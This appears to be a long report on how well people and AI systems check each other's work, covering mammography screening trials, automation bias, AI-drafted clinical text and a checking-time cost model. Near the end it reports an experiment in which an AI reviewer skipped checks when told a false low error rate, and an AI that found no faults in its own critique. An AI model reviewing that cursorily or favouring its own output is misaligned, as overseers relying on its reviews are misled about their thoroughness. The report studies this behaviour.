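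The AI flagged 1,345 such women, about one in eight of those screened. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check raised detection by about 10%. Two people had already read the images of all 11 women, and four of the cases had also gone to arbitration. One in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same proportion as in the centre's routine screening.

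The senior readers dismissed most flags quickly, spending no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases. The most common reason for dismissal was that nothing had changed since the woman's last mammogram. Based on the recorded times, the reviews took roughly 12 hours in total, or about an hour for each extra cancer. Two or three readers took part in each review, so each extra cancer took two to three hours of readers' time. By comparison, the second reader in English screening needs about 1,280 readings to find one extra cancer, which takes about 21 hours at an average of about a minute per reading.

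This makes an AI-directed check look very efficient, but the Scottish figure leaves out the recalls and the cost of the software. A check limited to women whom human readers have cleared can add recalls but not remove them, whereas an ordinary second reader helps to reduce them.

The number of cancers that the senior readers dismissed is also not yet known. In London, about 3% of the AI flags that arbitrators overruled were for cancers that were diagnosed later. At that rate, roughly 40 of the 1,290 women whom the Scottish readers decided not to recall would be diagnosed by the next screening round. The true number could be quite different, because the two studies used different AIs with different thresholds for flagging a case. De Vries and colleagues plan to monitor interval cancers, but they did not yet have three years of follow-up.

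To save labour as well, de Vries and colleagues simulated letting the AI replace the second reader whenever it and the first reader both decided against recalling a woman. Combined with the extra check, this would have kept the 10% gain in detection and left recalls about the same. The number of human readings would have fallen by 31% if one person reviewed each extra case, but by only 19% if three did.

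In Germany, Lehnen and colleagues sent everything the AI flagged to the consensus meeting. Cases discussed rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. The radiologists therefore discussed about 86 more cases and recalled about 15 more women for each of the 10 cancers that only the AI had flagged.

### What did the large prospective programmes test?

Three programmes have used AI in screening tens or hundreds of thousands of women, but only one used it as an independent reader.

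| Programme | Role of the AI | Result with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Independent reader | 261 cancers (one radiologist and AI) | 250 cancers (two radiologists) |
| MASAI, Sweden | Triage tool and visible aid | Sensitivity 80.5% | Sensitivity 73.8% |
| PRAIM, Germany | Triage tool and visible aid | 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women | 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women |

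Sossavi and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, the AI and one radiologist found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did and led to slightly fewer recalls (1,556 compared with 1,629). All three readers examined every mammogram, and the researchers worked out from those readings what each pair would have achieved. As in London, the radiologists did not work in the arrangement being tested, because each knew that another radiologist would also read the images.

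MASAI randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the AI's marks on mammograms scoring 8 or more, so their readings of these were not independent of the AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, which cover about 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 18% with AI support. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44% reduction in screen readings.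 MASAI is therefore good evidence that most women do not need a second human reader when an AI sorts the cases and assists the first reader with its marks. The trial cannot separate the benefit of the sorting from that of the marks.

MASAI also reversed the usual default for women in the top 1% of AI risk scores. They were to be recalled unless the radiologist identified an obvious false positive, according to Sossavi and colleagues. A rule like this limits how many correct flags people can dismiss, but it is practical only where the AI's flags are usually worth following up.

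The PRAIM study took place in routine screening at 12 German sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software to read the mammograms with 201,079 for whom no radiologist did. The software labelled more than half of all mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's list. For a small number of highly suspicious ones, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram normal.

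The software showed this alert 2,233 times, on fewer than 1% of mammograms. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 detected cancers. About one alert in 11 led to a detected cancer, compared with one flag in 122 in GEMINI. GEMINI's AI had a harder task, because it was looking for cancers that two readers and arbitration had missed. But it also flagged far more women, and readers who see mostly false flags will dismiss most of them.

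The overall gain in PRAIM is less certain than that in MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the software. They used it more often on mammograms that the AI classified as normal, and Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust for this statistically. For 107,769 women, both radiologists used the software and saw the same labels, so an AI error could have misled both.

These systems have improved on the computer-aided detection (CAD) of the 2000s, which produced about 400 false marks for every true one. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) found too little evidence to say whether CAD could replace a second radiologist.

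### Who does the extra work?

Replacing one of two human readers with an AI can increase or reduce arbitration. In Sossavi and colleagues' review, the change ranged from a 21% decrease in ScreenTrustCAD to a 305% increase in an Australian simulation. The change depends heavily on the threshold at which the AI flags a case. With a stricter threshold, the Australian increase was 113%.

A stricter threshold also lowers detection. In a Danish simulation that the review covers, it cut the increase in arbitrations from 78% to 38%, but detection fell from 5.5 to 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for two human readers. The organisation has to decide how many false flags its arbitrators can handle for each extra fault found.

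The right threshold can also change. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI alongside live screening at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the threshold using mammograms from 2016. In 2023, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI had been a real second reader, its flags would have overwhelmed the arbitrators during those two weeks. Changes in equipment may be one cause of the higher rates, since in the older records the AI flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

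An AI second reader may save time for some staff while adding work for others. At some UK services, radiographers read mammograms but do not arbitrate. Using AI as the second reader there could free radiographers but add arbitration work for radiologists, who are in short supply. The same could happen in an office where an AI replaces a junior reviewer and its objections all go to a senior manager.

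An AI that reads independently raises more correct objections, because it never sees the first reader's verdict and so cannot defer to it. In the UK records, it flagged more than twice as many of the first reader's misses as a second person did. But people settled the disagreements, and they confirmed few of the AI's extra catches. They would probably confirm more if the AI marked fewer harmless spots, compared each mammogram with the previous one and showed how confident it was, three changes that Warren and colleagues suggest. An AI that checks documents could similarly point to the exact sentence and the source that contradicts it, so that the arbitrator can verify the objection.

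The comparisons between an AI and a human second reader don't show how first readers will behave once the second person is gone, including whether they will rely more on the software. The hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD has used an AI in place of one radiologist since mid-2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024), and has compared its results with those from 2018 and 2019. That comparison includes the effect of any change in the first readers' behaviour, but can't separate it from the effects of everything else that changed at the hospital over those years.

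## How well do people check work an AI has already done?

When an AI and a radiologist read a mammogram independently, the AI's answer doesn't influence the radiologist's. But in many workplaces the AI goes first, and the person checking its work sees its answer before forming their own. In experiments, radiologists have both accepted an AI's mistakes and overruled it when it was right.

### Correcting an AI's mammogram readings

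In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to act as second readers of 220 women's mammograms. An AI or one of five other radiologists had already marked anything suspicious. For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose which cases showed the AI's marks and, separately, in which cases to reveal who the first reader was. All marks were plain boxes, so that their appearance would not reveal the source. Second readers could accept, remove or add marks, and their decision was final.

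The researchers counted each breast separately, which gives 1,760 readings. The table combines both kinds of first reader.

| First reader's result | Readings | What the second reader changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | Found 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | Removed 193 (49%) |
| Correct find | 316 | Dismissed 13 (4%) |
| Correct all-clear | 998 | Added 55 false alarms (6%) |

On balance, the second readers found 7 more cancers and removed 138 false alarms. The same cancer can appear up to four times in these counts, once for each second reader.

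The second reading helped in different ways depending on who had gone first.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reader alone | Sensitivity, final | Specificity, first reader alone | Specificity, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The second reader mainly found additional cancers when a radiologist had read first, but mainly removed false alarms when the AI had, though not enough to make up for the AI's lower specificity. Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The paper's abstract presents the final figures for AI-first reading as if they were the AI's own accuracy.

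Second readers dismissed 13 correct findings, all of them made by the AI. About 184 of the readings that began with the AI involved a cancer, so these dismissals lowered sensitivity by roughly 7 percentage points. Without them, the AI arrangement would have found slightly more cancers than the all-human one.

#### Were the second readers more sceptical of the AI?

After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first as when a radiologist did. Most of the difference came from second readers removing the AI's false alarms. They may have been more sceptical of the AI, but its mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's marks on large, harmless calcium deposits and only 21% of its marks on harmless masses. A radiologist reading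 first would probably flag few of those calcium deposits, and the adjustment doesn't account for how obvious a mistake was.

The random disclosure is better evidence of scepticism. When second readers knew that the first reader was an AI, they corrected a larger share of its readings, 19.1% rather than 13.6%. These percentages appear to be shares of all the AI's readings, right or wrong, since second readers corrected nearly half of first-reader errors.

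Knowing the source doesn't seem to explain why readers dismissed the cancers, because 7 of the 13 dismissals happened when the source was disclosed and 6 when it wasn't. Most of these cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the AI's many false alarms may have worn the readers down, or that its boxes fitted the tumours poorly.

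These results come from an artificial test in which about two in five of the women had cancer and the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare. At a realistic cancer rate, the readers' decisions would lead to the recall of 168 to 208 of every 1,000 women, compared with about 40 in English screening. The published figures also aren't fully consistent, since the stated specificities imply about 306 false alarms by first readers, not 394. Hera-MI, which makes the AI, is among the authors' affiliations, although the main result isn't favorable to its product.

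### Missing marks can do more harm than wrong ones

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied what happens when an AI misses a cancer. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI's marks. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

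The readers did worse with AI on the cancers it had missed, where their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They did better on the healthy women it had wrongly flagged, where their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

Eye tracking showed that readers paused slightly less often on the missed cancers (0.44 pauses per second compared with 0.47). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area.

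Another explanation is that the readers flagged fewer women overall in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Every reader used the AI in that round, so the design can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of seeing the cases again. The AI's marks may also have reassured readers, because it marked anything scoring at least 10 out of 100 and displayed the score with each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, scoring 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had flagged something on it without AI, but only two did after seeing those low scores.

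*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar shift with a different group of readers. AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut the mean reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Both experiments used far more cancers than screening would contain. Readers in the second also flagged many more healthy women than the original screening readers had, which left more false positives for AI support to reduce.

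The cases that mislead an AI may also be unusually hard for people. Gommers asked nine Dutch screening radiologists to read 150 mammograms with and without AI. In 48 of these, the AI gave a cancer a low score or a healthy woman a high one. Without AI, the radiologists found 80% of the cancers that the AI scored high enough to mark, but only 27% of those it scored low.

The AI's scores made the radiologists' ratings of the misleading cases even worse. Gommers measured how well the ratings separated women with cancer from women without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For these 48 cases, the result fell from 0.38 without AI to 0.21 when all the AI's findings were visible from the start. For the other 102 cases, it rose from 0.90 to 0.97.

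The radiologists' sensitivity on the cancers with low AI scores fell from 27% to 12%, but this could be due to chance because, judging from the percentages, there were only nine such cancers. Even so, the radiologists were already likely to miss these cancers, and the AI's low scores gave them no reason to look again.

### Does it help to judge before seeing the AI's answer?

Some AI systems suggest an overall grade as well as marking spots. Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, whose categories run from normal to highly suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested category. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

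| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No AI had produced these suggestions, although the radiologists believed one had. The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap includes both the help from the correct ones and the harm from the wrong ones. RSNA (2023), the radiologists' society that published the experiment, took the results to support the idea that AI assistance makes radiologists prone to automation bias.

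One possible remedy is to have radiologists form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Pesapane and colleagues tested this with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. In half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding. In the other half, they decided first and could change their minds after seeing it.

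The radiologists followed the AI's wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they judged the case before seeing the advice, they changed a correct decision to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Judging first therefore gave little protection, although six readers are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The two rates also measure slightly different things, because the first includes mistakes the radiologists would have made without the advice, while the second counts only correct answers they changed after seeing it.

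This weakens the suggestion, made earlier about pathologists, that a second reviewer should write down a view before reading the first reviewer's. The record of that initial view is still useful, but a reviewer who is free to revise it may move towards the AI's view.

Reviewers who judge a case correctly may still act on an AI's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology trainees, the trainees changed the patient's management to fit a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly. An employer who compares reviewers' judgements before and after they see an AI's output should therefore also compare what they decided to do.

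The radiologists in Gommers's study also tried a version in which the AI's marks appeared only when they clicked a button. This made no significant difference to their accuracy, but they could see the AI's overall category for the mammogram from the start, so they never judged without the AI's advice. Seven of the nine preferred to see the marks on request.

Pesapane and colleagues had more success with heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The rate of following wrong advice fell to 17.8% when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second. However, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps on their third reading of the same mammograms. If the researchers changed only the category, a mismatch with the heatmap could also have revealed that the advice was false. A real AI error might come with an equally mistaken heatmap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence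 of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

### Looking without noticing

People may follow an AI because they search less, or because they search as usual but take in less of what they see. Cymek and colleagues found signs of the latter in their circuit-board experiment, in which 42 students inspected 320 images for defects such as cracked parts and bad soldering. About half worked alone. The others believed a robot had already checked the boards, after watching an industrial arm pass a webcam over some of them. The robot inspected nothing, and the researchers made the marks attributed to it.

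The robot marked the first three quarters of the images perfectly. In the last quarter, it failed to mark 5 of the 24 defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people checking after the robot found 3.3. The people checking after the robot therefore missed about 34%, compared with 15% for people working alone.

Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, reported similar effort and took equally long per image, with times falling from about 19 seconds at the start to 11 at the end. Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants who followed the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they uncovered. If so, a log showing that a reviewer opened every source behind an AI's draft wouldn't prove that the reviewer had read them properly.

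The evidence for this is fairly weak. It rests on five defects, and the result is statistically significant only under a test that assumes in advance which group will do worse. A conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. Nobody inspected items after a human inspector, so the experiment also doesn't show whether people respond differently to a machine.

Even with this loss of attention, if participants left the robot's correct marks in place, the two together found about 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for a person alone. But a reliable system could get worse without warning. In an editorial on Taib's experiment, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues might overlook a change in an AI's performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases.

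### When do people distrust an AI, and when do they defer to it?

London arbitrators dismissed many of an AI's correct flags, and the Swedish consensus panel recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Yet readers in the experiments above often accepted an AI's mistakes. The difference probably depends partly on what the AI gives them to check. A box around a spot is a specific claim, and a radiologist can often see within seconds that the spot is a harmless calcium deposit. Checking an all-clear requires searching the whole image again. A suggested category is also hard to refute, because neighbouring categories differ only in degree.

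This fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. The same review reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. But even the most experienced radiologists in Pesapane's experiment followed 30% of the wrong recommendations they saw first.

Distrusting flags and trusting all-clears can also be a reasonable response to how often each is right. Suppose an AI screens 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, and flags 80 of those with cancer and 500 of those without. Only about one flag in seven is correct, but of the 9,420 women it clears, only 20 have cancer. A reader who accepts every all-clear will be right 99.8% of the time but miss all 20 cancers. This will seem to the reader like a good policy, since most of those cancers won't come to light for months or years.

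An AI's agreement can also make people more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's result. When they changed their grade, some said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

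Doctors can also gain too little from a good AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have gained little because they distrusted the model, or because they asked it narrower questions than the researchers did.

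### Do doctors catch errors in AI-written text?

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 such messages with drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four.

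The doctors nevertheless liked the drafts, and 90% agreed they were trustworthy. Someone who misses most errors will underestimate how common they are. In this test, 22% of the drafts were faulty, but a doctor who noticed a third of those would have seen errors in only about 7% of drafts.

The experiment had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the doctors missed these errors because an AI wrote the drafts. They might have missed as many in a colleague's draft, and might have made other mistakes if they had written from scratch. Experienced auditors reviewing a junior's work have also rarely found more than half of the planted errors.

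In everyday use, many AI drafts never reach a patient. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. In a Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 529 of 919 replies, but only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. People probably discard the obviously poor drafts, so the remaining errors are likely to be in drafts that look good.

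Polished writing can hide many of the drafts' weaknesses. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study that compared AI drafts with doctors' own replies in 146,000 conversations. The drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) adds that they often missed the clinical context. A doctor reading only the message and the draft could easily overlook that, because the missing fact is in the patient's record.

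#### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that compared doctors who received some erroneous advice from a language model with a control group who received only correct advice. All the doctors had training in the use of AI, and consulting the model was voluntary. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the control group scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower. For the single most likely diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points.

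Both groups had an AI, so the trial shows what happens when some of the AI's advice is wrong. AI-Rx presents the result as the effect of using AI, but the trial doesn't show whether doctors would have done better without one. It does suggest that training and the freedom to ignore the advice are not enough to protect people from the AI's errors.

Specialists reviewing a narrower kind of output have done better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of a medical AI's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the AI identified most of these, and doctor and AI together made fewer errors overall. One invented detail was a feature of a heart scan that the scan report had not explicitly mentioned, which a cardiologist could check by reading the report. However, the 6.5% includes only responses where cardiologists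 noticed an invention, so the true rate may be higher.

Reviewers also do well when they already know what a text should say. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can remember what the patient said and notice a wrong word. A second reviewer who wasn't there and has no recording can't check the note this way.

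### Code and data labels

The evidence on programmers is more about their checking habits than their detection rates. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 studies and describe the findings as fragmented, with reports of both better and worse code. They quote an industry report in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code, yet fewer than half consistently verified it. Those who didn't may have been short of time, or may have expected automated tests or a colleague to catch errors.

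Code is easier to check than most text because a developer can run it. A failed test gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. But tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for. Garousi and colleagues mention warnings that generated code can look plausible while containing wrong assumptions or insecure patterns. If the same AI writes the program and its tests, a wrong assumption about what the customer wanted could pass unnoticed in both.

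Annotators label text or images used to train or test AI systems. When they start from a model's suggested label, their task resembles the one in the BI-RADS experiments. If they respond as the radiologists did, they will accept many wrong suggestions, especially where neighbouring labels differ only slightly. The finished labels would then agree with the model too often, and anyone using them to test that model would overestimate its accuracy. But annotators often judge simpler material than mammograms, and may find a wrong label obvious. A project could measure the effect by planting wrong suggestions and comparing the resulting labels with those of annotators who see no suggestions.

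### Why is text harder to check than an image?

Unlike a mammogram reader, someone checking a drafted reply must judge several things, such as whether each statement is true, whether it applies to this patient and whether the tone is right. Each may require a different source, and a reviewer can check one carefully without ever thinking of another. The share of errors caught therefore depends on which kinds of error the researchers planted, so a rate from one set of drafts may not apply to another.

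Omissions are especially hard to catch. *For the record* explains that reviewers have to recognise what is absent, whereas a wrong statement is at least on the page. If a draft tells a patient how to take a new medicine but leaves out a dangerous interaction, every sentence may still be correct. The doctor has to think of the interaction independently or look up the patient's other medicines. A cancer that the AI failed to mark is a similar omission, but a radiologist can still find it by searching the image.

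Fluent wording may add to the problem. People often treat clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, but an AI can describe an invented fact as smoothly as a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent wording makes automation bias more likely, though the studies it covers did not test this directly. A fair test would give reviewers the same errors in polished and rough drafts.

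Checking can also take longer than drafting. In studies that *For the record* reviews, an AI took about a minute to draft a note on a 15-minute appointment, while clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one. An employer who introduced the AI to save time may not allow enough time for editing, and the easiest way for staff to make up the difference is to read less closely.

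Finally, a patient who receives slightly wrong advice may get better anyway or never connect a later problem with the message, so the doctor has no reason to become more careful. Testing a hospital's AI regularly on separate cases, as Clauser advises, would show how often the AI is wrong. To learn how often reviewers notice its errors, the hospital would also have to add known errors to the drafts they check, and stop those drafts before they reach a patient.

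## How should a chain of human and AI reviewers be arranged?

In most of the AI studies so far, either one person checked an AI's work or an AI and a person read the same case separately. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) instead gave four researchers, acting as supervisors, the same AI critique of a paper. ICLR, a machine learning conference, had rejected the paper in 2025. ChatGPT-5.1 read the manuscript and wrote the critique without a score. Each supervisor then assessed the critique and scored the paper. All four could also open the paper, but only two did.

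| Who scored the paper | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The conference's four reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 | 5.75 |
| Four supervisors given the AI critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 |

On the conference's scale, 3 is a rejection, 8 is an acceptance, and 5 and 6 are just below and just above the threshold. All four supervisors started from the same list of strengths and weaknesses, which Wang and colleagues suggest may have anchored them. An editor who saw only their scores might mistake them for four independent judgments that the paper was borderline.

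A shared AI input also limits what extra reviewers can find. Suppose an AI critique leaves out 20% of a paper's faults, and each person who reads only the critique overlooks 20% of the faults it mentions. Even if their errors are independent, one person then misses 36% of all faults, two miss 23%, and four miss just over 20%. Adding more readers of the critique could never bring the share missed below 20%. Four people who each read the paper itself and independently missed 20% of its faults would together miss only 0.16%.

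However, one paper proves very little. Nobody scored it under the same conditions without the critique, so the supervisors might have agreed anyway. The researchers also chose this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed strongly, and a new group would probably have disagreed less even without an AI. The two supervisors who opened the paper both gave it a 5, so reading it did not lead them to different scores.

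All four supervisors found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought it reduced quality and worried that the critique might be biased. The supervisors' answers are evidence about workload, but not about whether they judged the paper correctly.

Wang and colleagues also had the AI check critiques. It found faults in all four of the human reviewers' critiques but none in its own. It gave the paper an 8 based on its own critique, while the four supervisors had given it a 5 or 6. The AI may have favoured its own work, but it also scored generously from the human critiques, inferring an average of 7. Its critique also followed a detailed template, so it may actually have had fewer faults. Still, an organisation shouldn't count an AI's approval of its own draft as a second review without testing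 how many of its own errors the AI finds.

### Do several AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

AI reviewers are cheap enough that an organisation could run several on every output. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) compared eight set-ups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each set-up sorted 1,200 questions that MPs had put to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. The set-ups had different instructions, and some included worked examples or asked the model to reason before answering.

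On 191 of the 1,199 questions with complete results (16%), all eight set-ups chose the same topic and the human coders chose a different one. Each set-up agreed with the human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions, so if the set-ups had erred independently, all eight would have been wrong together on fewer than one question in 10,000.

Not all of these are AI mistakes, because some questions fit two topics. For example, a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis could reasonably count as law and crime or social welfare. But ambiguity alone would not make all eight set-ups produce the same alternative so often.

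Suppose an organisation ran all eight and sent a question to a person only when their answers differed. In Yorke's data, people would see 291 questions, about a quarter of the total. The default set-up differed from the human coders on about 365 questions, but 191 of these would never reach a person because the AIs all agreed. Similarly, a cancer that both mammogram readers miss never goes to arbitration.

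Running the same set-up again adds even less. When Yorke repeated the default set-up five times, pairs of runs differed on fewer than 3% of labels on average.

All eight set-ups used one model, so they can't show how many errors models from different developers share. An organisation could measure this as it would for people, by giving two models the same faulty outputs and counting how many faults both miss.

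### When is another check worth the time?

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets out a rule for how long to check an AI's draft. It treats checking as a search. Let d be the share of drafts that contain a fault, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes it will cost someone later if nobody finds it. The chance of having found the fault after V minutes is

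1 − e^(−V/κ)

One more minute of checking finds about 1/κ of the faults that remain, and each one found saves c − R minutes. Another minute is therefore worth spending as long as the share of drafts with an unfound fault is above

d* = κ/(c − R)

A reviewer who starts from d reaches that point after κ × ln(d/d*) minutes. Lijo gives an example in which a fault takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. The threshold d* is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If 2% are faulty, about 4 minutes is enough.

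In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain a fault when the reviewer stops. A more accurate AI therefore saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, unless its error rate falls below the threshold. Making faults easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, lowers the threshold and improves the finished work.

If the first reviewer follows this rule, they stop when the remaining error rate is just low enough that more checking isn't worthwhile, so a second reviewer who searches in the same way and at the same speed should not check at all. A second review is worth the time if the second reviewer can find the remaining faults faster, perhaps because of different expertise, or if the first reviewer stopped too early.

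A first reviewer who trusts the drafts too much may stop checking too early. If 10% of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes that only 1% are, the reviewer following the rule stops after less than a minute, with 8.5% of drafts still faulty. A second reviewer who knew the true rate would spend another 11 or 12 minutes on each draft, but one who shared the false belief would see no reason to check.

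In this example, Lijo's formula implies that trusting an AI ten times too much wastes about 33 minutes per draft, once later losses are included, while trusting it ten times too little wastes only 7. These estimates assume that each draft has at most one important fault and that steady searching would eventually find it. No amount of searching would reveal some faults, such as an invented figure whose source the reviewer doesn't have.

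### How did an AI reviewer respond to a stated error rate?

In October 2026, Lijo tested part of this theory on an AI reviewer. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo put a wrong figure into some of the drafts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the drafts. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one line at a time, and nine lookups covered a whole brief.

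The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, and it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes / 600 minutes). When the instructions stated the true error rate, the reviewer behaved as follows.

| Stated error rate | What the AI reviewer did |
|---|---|
| 2% | Checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews |
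| 5% | Checked every line in 54% of reviews |
| 10% or more | Checked every line in all reviews |

The reviewer checked more as the error rate rose, but it nearly always checked everything or nothing, whereas under the rule its checking should increase gradually. Partial checks would have had some value, because even a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Understating the error rate to the reviewer did considerable harm. When 30% of drafts were wrong but the instructions said 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the instructions gave the true rate. At the stated time values, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused errors equivalent to 135 minutes.

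Warning the reviewer hardly helped. In another 40 reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing. The problem was a lack of effort. Under the false or true rate, the reviewer looked up a line exposing the wrong figure in 20 reviews and corrected the figure in all of them.

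Telling an AI reviewer "a colleague has already approved this draft" might make it check less in the same way, though Lijo did not test that. The experiment covered one model, which was following the costs in its instructions, and can't show how people would respond.

It also included a case without planted errors, in which the Haiku drafts were already correct. Having Sonnet review them corrected nothing, cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. To justify dropping a review, an organisation needs evidence that errors are rare. Lijo's rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the highest acceptable error rate, which gives the number of outputs in a row that have to pass a careful audit without a fault. For a limit of 1%, that is about 300.

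### How many outputs should someone read again?

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 300 of them are faulty, and each reader misses 20% of faults. The first reader catches 240 and misses 60. The organisation can have a second person read everything, or only the 2,000 outputs that look riskiest. Suppose those 2,000 hold 60% of the faults.

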